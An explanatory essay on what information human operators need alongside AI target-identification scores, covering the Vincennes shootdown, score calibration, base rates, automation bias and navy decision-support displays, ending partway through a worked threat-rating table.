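# What explanations human operators need from AI systems that identify targets

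## The identification task, the score and the kinds of explanation

Armed forces use computer systems to search radar returns, sonar recordings and aerial pictures for objects that might be targets. The system marks an object and usually gives it a score, and a person decides whether to believe it. It is still unclear what else that person should see with the score, and whether an explanation would help them judge or only make them more likely to agree.

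AI systems that identify targets for human operators are decision-support systems. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decision support, in which a person uses the output to make a decision, from physical control, such as guiding a missile in the last stretch of its flight. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives several examples of decision-support systems now in service, including the US military's Maven Smart System.

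In the basic arrangement, a sensor records something and the aid (the AI or other automated system) proposes what it is. The operator accepts the proposal, rejects it, or looks further, perhaps by zooming in or asking for a second picture.

Several steps come between sensing an object and attacking it, and different people often do them. Detection means deciding that something is there. Classification sorts it into a kind, such as aircraft, lorry or tracked vehicle. Identification determines what it is and whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian. Approval of an attack depends on things the sensor data don't include, such as the rules of engagement. A radar operator or image analyst typically does the early steps, and a commander approves the attack, often without having seen the sensor data.

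### Iran Air Flight 655

A standard case in this field predates machine-learning aids. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with about 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers and displays.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's radar picked up the airliner at a range of 47 nautical miles, and the first missile hit it seven minutes and eight seconds later. A console operator entered the new track as "unknown, assumed enemy". The ship's identification supervisor then queried the aircraft's transponder using identification-friend-or-foe equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the coded reply. Military aircraft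 send Mode II codes, while any aircraft can send Mode III. The supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit.

The investigators concluded that he probably saw it because his query equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment kept receiving signals from near the airfield while the airliner flew away, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The computer's record of the track showed only one code throughout, Mode III 6760, which air traffic control had assigned to the flight.

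The other error concerned altitude. Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missile struck at 13,500 feet. But in the last minute, the sailor who relayed tactical information reported that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings as head of US Central Command, wrote that the captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same readout in front of him and made no attempt to check. The adviser trusted the people he worked with. The captain, William Rogers, was busy with a gun battle against Iranian speedboats, and the large displays he was watching could not show altitude in real time.

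Navy medical officers suggested that the crew believed in a descent that never happened because of "scenario fulfillment", in which a man already convinced that he was tracking an F-14 unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later account by the director of the navy's historical command, attributes the error to a change of track numbers. According to Cox, the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and had given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got an accurate answer about the navy jet instead of the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link. However, their timeline shows that one console operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the impact and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, which is at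 least consistent with Cox's version.

The system's data did not support the crew's judgement, but did not necessarily prove it wrong. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type; that remained a human decision. He thought that the sensors gave no clear sign that the contact was *not* an F-14, and that even a climbing aircraft at nine miles could have attacked. Crist thought that the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

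Crowe also recommended changing the displays so that a commander could separate crucial information from the rest and see at a glance whether a contact was climbing. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher trace the navy's later research programme on such displays to this incident and others of the period.

### A vehicle marked 0.87

Aegis in 1988 supplied data and left the identification to the crew. A modern aid proposes the identification itself. Suppose that a drone photographs a country road, and an aid marks one vehicle in the picture as a missile launcher with a score of 0.87. The operator is an image analyst who must decide whether to pass the identification to a commander. The screen could look like any of these:

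| What the operator gets | What is on the screen |
|---|---|
| The bare marking | A box around the vehicle and the words "missile launcher" |
| The score alone | The box, the words and "0.87" |
| The score with reasons for this detection | The box, the words and "0.87"; shading over a long cylinder on the rear deck; a line of text, "cylinder on rear deck, four axles" |
| The score with a description of the system | The box, the words and "0.87"; a note that the developers trained the aid on summer pictures of desert, have not tested it over snow, and found that it most often mistakes fuel tankers for launchers |

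Now suppose that the vehicle is in fact a fuel tanker. An analyst given only the marking has to judge from the picture, and can't tell whether the aid found a strong match or a marginal one. The score shows how strong the match was, and 0.87 calls for a different kind of attention from 0.55. The reasons give the analyst something to check. If the shading shows that the aid responded to the cylinder, the analyst may realise that a tanker has one too. But the shading doesn't show that the aid often makes this mistake. The description does, and it gives the analyst a reason to look for hoses and valves, though it can't settle whether this particular vehicle is one of the mistakes.

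The difference also matters if the drone flies over snow. The shading may look just as sensible, because the cylinder is still there. Only the description gives the analyst reason to doubt every score the aid produces that day.

The reasons for a detection concern one output, while a system description covers the aid as a whole: its data sources, training, test conditions and typical errors. Researchers outside the military make much the same distinction. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, separates the prediction itself from information about that prediction and from information about the model and its training data. In the example, "missile launcher" is the prediction, the 0.87 and the shading are information about the prediction, and the note about deserts and tankers is information about the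 model.

Probasco and colleagues use an example from disaster relief to show why the last kind of explanation might matter. A model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They recommend that developers test a system under varied conditions and tell users where it performs well and where it performs poorly.

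An operator can study a system description in training or at a briefing before the mission, but the reasons for a detection don't exist until the aid has made it, which may be when the operator has least time to read. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) makes a related distinction between display transparency, a real-time view of what a system is doing, and explainability, which looks back at the logic behind an output. It takes the view that explanations in fast-moving situations mostly improve the operator's understanding for next time.

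### What the number means

The 0.87 is a confidence score that the aid attaches to one identification. People usually read it as the probability that the identification is right, which is safe only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often the aid is right. Over many cases, about 87 in 100 of the vehicles scored at about 0.87 should turn out to be launchers. If only 60 do, the aid is overconfident. Reliability is the share of *all* the aid's identifications that are right, whatever their scores. An aid with a reliability of 70% can still have good grounds for giving 0.87 to a particular vehicle.

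Both depend on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among the objects that the aid examines. Suppose an aid marks 90% of the launchers it examines and 2% of the other vehicles. In a district with 2,000 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it marks 1,800 launchers and 160 other vehicles, so about 92% of its marks are right. In a district with only 100 launchers among the same number of vehicles, the same aid marks 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so about 31% of its marks are right.

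The score goes wrong in the same way. Suppose that 0.87 was an accurate probability in the first district.

- A probability of 0.87 means odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1.
- The odds before anyone looked at the picture were 1 to 4 (2,000 launchers against 8,000 other vehicles), so the picture multiplied them by about 27.
- In the second district the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplied by 27, they come to about 0.27 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.21.

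(This assumes that launchers look the same in both districts, and that the other vehicles do too.) If an aid still prints 0.87 there, the score is too high by a factor of four, and an operator could not tell this from the picture.

The operator's own performance needs measures as well. When an operator accepts an identification that is right, that is a hit. When they accept one that is wrong, it is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of right identifications that they accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong ones that they accept. (The aid has hits and false alarms of its own: the 90% and the 2% above.) Neither rate means much alone, since an operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate. Psychologists therefore combine them into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well a person tells the two kinds of case apart:

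d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. An operator who accepts 84% of the right identifications and 16% of the wrong ones has a d′ of about 2. So does an operator who accepts 98% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, because z(0.98) is about 2.05 and z(0.50) is 0. The two are equally good at telling launchers from tankers, but the second says yes more readily. How readily an operator says yes is called the response criterion. It is usually measured as minus half the sum of the two z values, which is 0 for the first operator and about −1 for the second.

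The distinction is central to any test of explanations. Suppose that designers add shading and text to the screen, and operators go from accepting 84% of the right identifications to accepting 98%. If the same operators now also accept half of the tankers, the explanations have made them agree with the system more often without improving their judgement.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation raised no alert. An analyst makes the first kind of error by accepting the tanker as a launcher despite the clearly visible hoses, and the second by overlooking a real launcher in the next field because the aid drew no box around it. An explanation attached to a marking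 could not have prevented the second error, because the aid did not mark the launcher.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which an operator relies on an aid less than its accuracy warrants because it is a machine. Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard even when the aid's scores are well calibrated. An operator who accepts every identification scored 0.87 will be wrong 13 times in 100, and can do better only with information that separates the 13 wrong identifications from the 87 correct ones.

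To study how future officers respond to advice from algorithms, Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Including a human analyst let the researchers distinguish aversion to algorithms from a tendency to ignore all advice. The cadets were less prone to bias than the public. However, the task was a survey scenario with nothing at stake, and the researchers call the findings limited.

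They also cite the *Vincennes* as an example of harm from algorithm aversion, claiming that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the answer. According to the investigation record, Aegis gave no such answer, and the crew themselves entered "F-14" into the system. The crew disregarded raw data, which is a different failure and probably calls for a different remedy. The frigate *Sides*, some 18 miles away, is a better example of misplaced reliance. Her captain watched the same aircraft climb, noticed that it emitted no fighter radar signals and, by Cox's account, concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell anyone because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information.

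### Four views of what the operator needs

People who study or use these aids disagree about what information should accompany the 0.87. Some think a sound probability is enough, and that developers should concentrate on making it reliable. Others want the reasons for each identification so that the operator can check the evidence. They can cite the air-defence officers who told Liebhaber and Feher that a numerical threat rating implies more precision than it has. A third group thinks operators chiefly need to know how the system was built and where it fails, because only then can they tell when to discount its scores. Sceptics think explanations are the wrong remedy, because they may make an operator more willing to accept the aid's answer but no better at judging it.

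## The view that a sound probability score is enough

An analyst looking at the vehicle marked 0.87 can pass the identification on, drop it, or take a second look. The right choice depends on how likely the vehicle is to be a launcher and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do. People who think the score is enough argue that it gives the analyst the likelihood directly, in four characters. A paragraph of reasons takes longer to read, and the analyst must still estimate the probability from it.

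Developers can also grade a probability. Once someone has established what a vehicle was, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the aid's probability and the outcome, counting a launcher as 1 and anything else as 0. A lower Brier score is better. A probability of 0.87 gets 0.017 if the vehicle is a launcher and 0.757 if it isn't. If 87 in 100 such vehicles are launchers, reporting 0.87 gives an average of 0.113, while reporting 0.99 gives 0.128 and reporting 0.70 gives 0.142. The true probability always gets the best average, so nobody can improve the grade by exaggerating. Reasons such as "cylinder on rear deck" are much harder to grade, because a reason can be true of the vehicle even when the identification is wrong.

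### From a probability to a decision

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *W* the harm from striking a vehicle that isn't one, and *M* the harm from letting a launcher go. Suppose for simplicity that accepting the identification leads to a strike.

- Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*.
- Rejecting goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*.
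- Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means when *p* is larger than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrong strike and a missed launcher are equally bad, the probability threshold for accepting the identification is 0.5. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and 0.87 falls just short. Equivalently, the analyst should accept when the odds exceed *W* / *M*, where *W* is how bad a wrong strike is and *M* is how bad a miss is. A probability of 0.87 means odds of about 6.7 to 1, so it justifies acceptance only if a wrong strike is less than about 6.7 times as bad as a miss.

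Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, list some of the harms that mistakes cause. Firing on one's own side kills soldiers, lowers morale and makes units hesitant, and firing on civilians causes political trouble and alienates the local population. Failing to recognise an enemy can get the soldier killed. Nobody can convert all these harms into a common unit, but the formula needs only their ratio, which a commander can set before the mission. The aid then estimates the probability, and people decide how much each mistake matters. This division of labour is attractive, but it works only if the aid's number is in fact a probability.

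The analyst can use the same method to decide whether to take a second look. Suppose the time a second look takes counts as a loss of 2 units, on a scale where a missed launcher is a loss of 10 and a wrong strike 90, and assume that the second look settles whether the object is a launcher. At a probability of 0.87, accepting has an expected loss of 11.7 and rejecting 8.7, so looking again is clearly best. At 0.12, rejecting has an expected loss of only 1.2, so a second look isn't worth the time. With these losses, the analyst should look again at any probability between 0.20 and about 0.98.

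### The same score in another district

Launchers are rare, so a developer who wants enough of them to test on may well build a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers. The changed base rate then causes a larger error than in the earlier example of two districts. Suppose that a score of 0.87, or odds of about 6.7 to 1, was accurate on the test set, and that 2% of the vehicles under the drone are launchers. The starting odds were 1 to 1 on the test set and are 0.02/0.98 under the drone, so the odds of 6.7 must be multiplied by 0.02/0.98. This gives odds of about 0.14 to 1, a probability of about 0.12.

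If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an identification are equally bad, the analyst should accept at 0.87 and reject at 0.12, but the screen shows 0.87 in both places because the aid computes the score from the picture alone. An analyst could discover the error only by counting how many accepted identifications turned out to be right, and in a war the outcome of a strike may stay unclear for a long time. Perhaps nobody will ever check the vehicles the analyst rejected.

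Experiments can also hide the problem. Observers in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), by See, Davis and Kuperman, searched radar pictures for a Scud launcher, and every picture contained one. The researchers also note that the 1991 Gulf War, which prompted much of this research, produced no evidence that aircraft had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers.

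A computer can easily make the correction by multiplying the odds by the new starting odds and dividing by the old ones. Defenders of the score can fairly say that an aid that skips this step doesn't have a sound score. But someone has to supply the new base rate, and over hostile territory that rate is an intelligence estimate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, the corrected score could be from 0.06 to 0.26.

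It also matters which probability the screen shows, because an analyst may easily mistake an aid's hit rate (the share of launchers that it marks) for the chance that a particular mark is right, which can be far lower. *Automation Reliability and Dual-task Performance*, a summary of an experiment with a simulated surveillance task, recommends that aids avoid directly showing the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless objects left unmarked).

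### How developers calibrate a score

Most current aids use a neural network to classify what the sensor records. The last layer produces one raw number for each class, such as launcher or tanker. A standard formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number and dividing by the total, so the scores are all positive and add up to 1. They look like probabilities, but nothing in the formula makes them match how often the network is right. Training pushes the score of the correct class towards 1, and can keep doing so long after the network labels its training pictures correctly. As a result, the scores are often too high on new pictures.

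Developers correct this with a second set of labelled pictures that the network hasn't trained on. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by one constant before applying softmax. Suppose there are only two classes, and the raw number for "launcher" exceeds the one for "tanker" by 3.8. Softmax turns this into a score of 0.98. If the best constant for the second set is 2, the difference shrinks to 1.9 and the score to 0.87. The order of the classes stays the same, so the aid makes as many mistakes as before but gives them lower scores. Another method, binning, groups the second set by raw score and replaces each score with the share of its group that the network classified correctly.

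Calibration can vary even when accuracy barely changes, as *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) illustrates. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that handles both pictures and text, 500 synthetic targets such as striped red triangles, and tried six ways of getting it to express its uncertainty. Accuracy ranged only from 0.89 to 0.93, but the quality of the uncertainty estimates differed substantially. One measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence in a group of answers and the share of those answers that were right. Another was how often the model was confidently wrong, which mattered because the search system stopped examining an object once confidence was high enough. Coloured shapes are very different from vehicles on a road, but the result suggests that developers need to test the scores separately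 from the labels.

All these corrections depend on the second set resembling the pictures the aid will be used on. A constant that suits summer pictures of desert may be wrong over snow, where the same network produces different raw numbers. Objects of a kind that the developers never included are a worse problem. Softmax scores must add up to 1 across the known classes, so a farm trailer with a water tank must come out as some mixture of launcher and tanker, possibly with a high score for one of them. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, note that current classifiers perform poorly in such conditions, and that a training set may never fully capture a complex and changing environment. Arithmetic can correct for a change in base rate, but not for a change in how things look. For that, developers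 need labelled pictures from the new place, or a separate check that withholds the score when a picture is too unlike the training data.

### What operators have done with the number

Operators who have tried such aids have asked for the score. In the late 1990s the US Air Force tested an aid aboard the E-8C JSTARS, an aircraft whose radar watches vehicles on the ground. The aid searched radar images for mobile missile launchers, drew a box around each and added a label such as "TEL UP", meaning a launcher with its missile raised. It showed the probability only in a separate window. Riegler, Stewart and colleagues collected questionnaires from four operators for *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (1998). All four rated the importance of confidence levels 5 out of 5, and the only other item they all rated that highly was the description of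 the target. Three wanted the score on the display with the identification. One thought it would be necessary for targeting decisions and asked for something simple, "like 60, 70, 80%".

That is good evidence of what four people wanted, but the trial did not measure whether the score made them more accurate. Several operators also wanted the vehicle's height, width and length, which they could have checked. The launcher in See and colleagues' pictures was over 43 feet long, and the truck they had chosen as most likely to confuse observers was under 30 feet.

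A University of Haifa study, *Encoding and Displaying ATR Designations in SAR Images*, did measure accuracy. Twelve expert analysts examined radar images in which an aid had marked possible targets in one of three ways. Some images had a plain ellipse around each marked object. Others had a number giving the aid's confidence as below 0.70, about 0.80 or over 0.90, and a third kind showed the same three levels by the shape of the outline. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and sensitivity showed no major differences between the three. If anything, analysts did slightly better with the plain ellipses, with somewhat fewer false alarms, but the difference was only borderline significant.

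The analysts did use the ratings. As the aid's confidence fell, they accepted fewer real targets and fewer false ones. Their response criterion moved with the score, as the cost threshold implies it should, yet their overall performance was no better than with the ellipses. Perhaps the objects that the aid rated low also looked doubtful to the analysts, so the score added little to what experts could already see. With only twelve analysts, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Despite their own result, the researchers argue that confidence ratings would help in real work, but that remains a prediction.

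A score can also help before any operator sees it, because developers use it to decide which objects get a box. See and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Jauer and others in which operators found the target 67% of the time, both without an aid and with an aid that drew three false boxes per image. With one false box they found it 90% of the time, and with no false boxes 93%. In See and colleagues' own experiment, twelve observers searched 180 radar pictures both with and without an aid that drew four unscored boxes on each. The boxes made the observers more confident but no faster or more accurate, and when all four boxes were false, the observers did worse than with no aid. Raising the score an object needs to get a box would remove false boxes like these, but would also leave some real launchers unmarked.

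The strongest support for giving operators a probability score comes from Canadian research on a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the person targeted may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose unit is missing or broken, so the soldier needs to know how often a person who returns no answer is an enemy.

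Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of the project, describes the experiments. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had participants use a simulated version of the device, and tested whether it helped to inform them how reliable it was. They compared each participant's response criterion with the best possible one, which follows from the share of enemies and the costs:

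best criterion = ln[(share of non-enemies / share of enemies) × (*W* / *M*)] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, *W* is how bad it is to shoot someone who isn't an enemy, and *M* is how bad it is to spare an enemy. Suppose that 80% of the people who don't answer are enemies, that the two mistakes are equally bad, and that the soldier's d′ is 2. The best criterion is then about −0.7, which means shooting fairly readily. If only 60% are enemies, it is about −0.2. If 80% are enemies but shooting a friend or civilian is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, it rises to 0. A soldier whose criterion is lower than the best one is relying too much on the device's silence, and one whose criterion is higher is relying on it too little.

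Participants had difficulty estimating the device's reliability themselves. When the experimenters disclosed it, their trust and reliance became appropriate, as the cost threshold predicts, without any explanation of how the device worked. The figure described the device's reliability over many cases. It also amounted to a score for each case, because the device could only answer or stay silent and every silence meant the same thing. If an aid instead gives one vehicle 0.87 and the next 0.55, an operator who knows its overall reliability still doesn't know whether the 0.87 is sound.

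Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, who published their full account in 2011, then tested four ways for the device to display its reliability. The display showed reliability either as a proportion or through a picture element that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and it showed reliability and identity either together or separately. According to Bryant, the degrading picture raised sensitivity, meaning participants told friend from enemy better, and showing reliability and identity together led to more appropriate reliance. In the Haifa study, by contrast, neither numbers nor shapes improved sensitivity. A soldier who can take in the device's reliability at a glance may be better able to rely on the device when its reliability is high and on their own eyes when it is low.

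Gardony and colleagues expected a similar benefit for soldiers wearing augmented-reality displays. In their virtual-reality task, a figure in camouflage walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy while also watching nearby windows for civilians. An outline always surrounded the figure. In some blocks, the display also showed a bar or a row of ten dots that filled up according to the aid's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and grew more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers analysed data from 29 of the 36 active-duty soldiers who took part.

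Gardony and colleagues found little evidence that showing the estimate as dots or as a bar changed the overall error rate. The displays did seem to change which mistakes the soldiers made about distant figures whose camouflage was unmixed. With the outline alone, an estimated 18% of the figures they called enemies were friends. This rose to 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. About 38% of their "friend" answers were wrong whichever display they had. The soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy when they had only the outline, but not when they also had the estimate. The researchers take this as a sign that soldiers trust the aid more when they can't see well.

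The uncertainty around these figures is wide, and the interval printed for the bar doesn't contain the bar's own figure of 39%, so the dots are the safer evidence. The soldiers also answered after 3.3 seconds on average, when the aid's estimate for a distant figure was still poor. Even so, the result is worrying for the view that a number is enough, because although the display showed its uncertainty, soldiers apparently followed it when it gave them little useful information.

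Work since 2025 also finds that people respond to stated confidence. Kahn and colleagues described the adviser to their West Point cadets either as extensively tested for the conditions or as still being tested. The cadets changed their identification in 8.5% of cases after advice from the well-tested source and in 4.6% after advice from the other, while the comparison group from the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment chance decided whether the advice was right, so the well-tested source was no more accurate. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low AI confidence made clinicians trust and agree with the system less and take longer over the diagnosis.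 It also cites an experiment in which pilots who saw continuous updates of a system's confidence were less likely to follow it blindly.

People who follow a score will therefore make better decisions if it is sound and worse ones if it isn't. That strengthens the argument for spending money on calibration, but it also means that an operator offers little protection against an unsound score.

### False precision

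The air-defence officers' objection to numeric threat ratings is valid for the second decimal place. Suppose developers check 100 vehicles that the aid scored at about 0.87, and 87 turn out to be launchers. The true share could easily be from 0.80 to 0.94, and doubt about the base rate widens that range much further. Displaying "0.87" therefore suggests a difference from 0.85 that the developers have not established.

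This objection is to the score's format, which a defender of the score can change. The aid could print a range, round to the nearest ten (as the JSTARS operator suggested), or use words. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), which gives general design guidance, recommends turning confidence into categories or suggested actions, and keeping numbers for situations where people expect statistics. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes two designs for a soldier's tactical map, one with a text label for the uncertainty of each identification and one with a dot that the user can hover over.

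Each of these formats has problems. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which even experts misread simple error bars, and other research in which people understood frequencies, such as 1 out of 10, better than percentages. But their own display of ten dots, which they had expected to work best, did no better than the continuous bar. In the Haifa study, shapes and numbers produced similar results. Only the Canadian experiment found that the form of the display made a clear difference, so a better format may help, but designers can't rely on it.

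Categories can also hide distinctions that a commander needs. If the display calls everything above 0.8 "probable", a commander whose threshold is 0.9 cannot tell from that word which vehicles to accept and which to reject. Where the boundary between two words should lie depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be, and designers who fix it in advance make that judgement in the commander's place. A display could instead set the boundary at the commander's threshold, which would remove the false precision and keep the decision rule.

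### Combining the score with the operator's own evidence

If the decision depends only on a probability and the relative harm of each kind of error, a computer could apply the threshold by itself. The usual reason for keeping a person involved is that they know things the aid doesn't. For example, an analyst may have read a report that a launcher unit moved into the valley last night, and can raise the odds of a target. The score works well with this kind of evidence because the report is new information, so the analyst can multiply the odds by a factor that reflects how strong the report is.

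Evidence from the picture is harder to use. Suppose the aid gives a vehicle a sound 0.50 probability of being a launcher, and the analyst notices a long cylinder on the rear deck, a feature five times as common on launchers as on other vehicles in the area. Multiplying the odds by five gives 0.83. But if the cylinder is what raised the score to 0.50, the analyst has counted it twice, and the right answer is still 0.50. If the aid missed the cylinder because of a shadow, 0.83 may be right. Even a well-calibrated score is 0.50 in both cases, so the analyst can't use it to tell them apart.

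*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) proposes a display for submarine crews that has the same problem. When the aid can't classify a ship seen through the periscope with enough confidence, it shows a warning across the screen with a request for the operator's help. In the paper's example, neither "military" nor "civilian" scores high enough, and the "military" score is higher than it should be because the ship carries a harpoon. The operator can tell from the low scores that the picture needs another look, but not that the harpoon should be discounted.

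## The view that operators need the reasons for each identification

The main argument for giving operators the reasons for each identification is that they often need to see which piece of evidence their knowledge applies to before they can use it, and a score doesn't show them the evidence. If the submarine's display had shown that the harpoon raised the "military" score, an operator who recognised the ship as a whaler could have discounted the harpoon.

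The vehicle marked 0.87 shows how much the reasons can matter. In the first district, the starting odds that it was a launcher were 1 to 4, and the evidence in the image multiplied them by about 27. Suppose the aid reports that this factor came from a long cylinder, which is nine times as common on launchers as on other vehicles, and four axles, which are three times as common. The analyst then zooms in to check for both features.

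- If both items hold up, the odds are 0.25 × 9 × 3 = 6.75, which is a probability of 0.87.
- If the "cylinder" is a length of pipe lying beside the road, the analyst drops the 9. The odds are then 0.75, a probability of 0.43.
- If the cylinder is real but one of the axles belongs to a trailer parked behind, the analyst drops the 3. The odds are then 2.25, a probability of 0.69.

(This treats the two items as independent, and a bad item as merely missing. An analyst who can see that the deck is empty should go lower than 0.43.) If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, only the first correction reverses the decision. An analyst with only the 0.87 score might notice the pipe, but couldn't tell whether the aid had mistaken it for a cylinder. The list also prevents double counting, because an analyst who spots a real cylinder can see that the score already includes it.

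This works only if the list reports what actually produced the score, and if the operator has time to check the list and can recognise a bad item.

### The Basis for Assessment display

The US Navy tried to put this idea into practice after two opposite failures. The *Vincennes* had mistaken an airliner for an attacker, and the frigate *Stark* had failed to identify a real threat. Crews needed help distinguishing real threats from harmless aircraft, because a display that only made them more or less suspicious would have made one of these mistakes rarer and the other more common.

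The research programme that followed, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), produced a prototype decision-support system for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe its six parts in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. The top half of the screen, for quick decisions to shoot or hold fire, showed a summary of the selected track, a graph of its recent movements, and a timeline of the actions the crew should take as the track came closer. The lower half, for slower analysis, showed a list of all the tracks that needed attention, in order of priority; a comparison of the selected track with typical threats and non-threats; and the Basis for Assessment, which gave the reasons.

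The Basis for Assessment presented a hypothesis, such as "threat", and sorted the information behind it into supporting evidence, counter-evidence and assumptions. The assumptions were what an officer would have to believe to accept the hypothesis despite the counter-evidence. For example, an aircraft might fly straight at the ship while transmitting a civilian transponder code. Under "threat", its course is supporting evidence, the code is counter-evidence, and the assumption might be that the pilot is using a false code. Under "non-threat", the code is supporting evidence, the course is counter-evidence, and the assumption might be that the airway passes over the ship.

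The designers based this layout on psychological research which found that people handle contradictory evidence by building a story that accounts for all of it. They hoped that showing one story for each possible conclusion would counter people's tendency to form a few hypotheses from early data and then find it hard to add others, even when later data contradict the first ones. Hutchins and colleagues cite an experiment in which naval personnel trained in air defence showed this kind of confirmation bias in their normal duties.

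Reasons can also save time. One part of the display compared a track with typical values and used coloured chips to mark each reading as a fit, a misfit or unknown. An officer who moved the cursor over the chip for radar emissions might learn that the aircraft's radar was a Cyrano IV, which F-1 fighters carry, and that the threat was an Exocet missile. Without the display, the officer would have had to ask the electronic-warfare operator.

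Hutchins and colleagues call such displays "status" displays because they describe the situation. A "command" display tells the user what to do without giving reasons, so the user has to infer what situation might justify the instruction. Hutchins and colleagues expected that an officer told to engage a track would still want to go through a list of reasons first.

They report that the prototype significantly improved the decisions of experienced officers. But the officers had all six parts on the screen, so the result doesn't show how much the evidence list contributed. According to Liebhaber and Feher, navy personnel also considered the method that assessed and ranked the tracks too simple. The reasons a display gives are only as good as the rules that produce them, so the navy paid for a closer study of how officers judge a track.

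### How officers rate a track

The people in that study had served at sea in air-defence roles for three and a half years on average. The researchers identified 18 cues that they used to judge how threatening an aircraft was, though an officer typically used only 6 to 13 of them for any one aircraft. Each cue's weight depended on how often officers used it and how early they turned to it. Six stood out, in this order:

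1. origin (the country the aircraft most likely came from)
2. the transponder reply
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. closeness to a commercial air route
6. radar emissions

The others included speed, course, range and whether the aircraft was visibly carrying weapons.

The officers first formed an idea of what the aircraft was, such as an airliner or a military jet. Each type had what Liebhaber and Feher call a template: the cues that matter for that type, the range of values to expect for each cue, and a baseline threat rating. The officers then compared the aircraft with the template instead of simply adding up the evidence, and the worse the match, the higher they rated the threat.

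Liebhaber and Feher turned this into a rule-based algorithm. It starts with the template's baseline threat rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, and reads the six critical cues. Each value can move the rating up or down, and each unexpected value also lowers a separate measure of how well the aircraft fits the template. The algorithm stops if all six values are as expected. Otherwise, it reads the remaining cues, raising the fit for expected values and lowering it for unexpected ones, until the fit is back to 100% or the cues run out. Experienced officers supplied the information used to set the size of the adjustments. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8.

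In this worked example of one track, the speed adjustment comes from Liebhaber and Feher, and the other numbers are invented. The crew thinks the aircraft is an airliner, and the template's baseline rating is 1.5.

| Cue | Reading | As expected? | Fit | Threat rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Neutral country | Yes | 100% | 1.5 |
| Transponder | Civilian code | Yes | 100% | 1.5 |
| Intelligence | Nothing reported | Yes | 100% | 1.5 |
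| Altitude | 10,000 feet (template: at least 20,000) | No | 90% | 2.3 |
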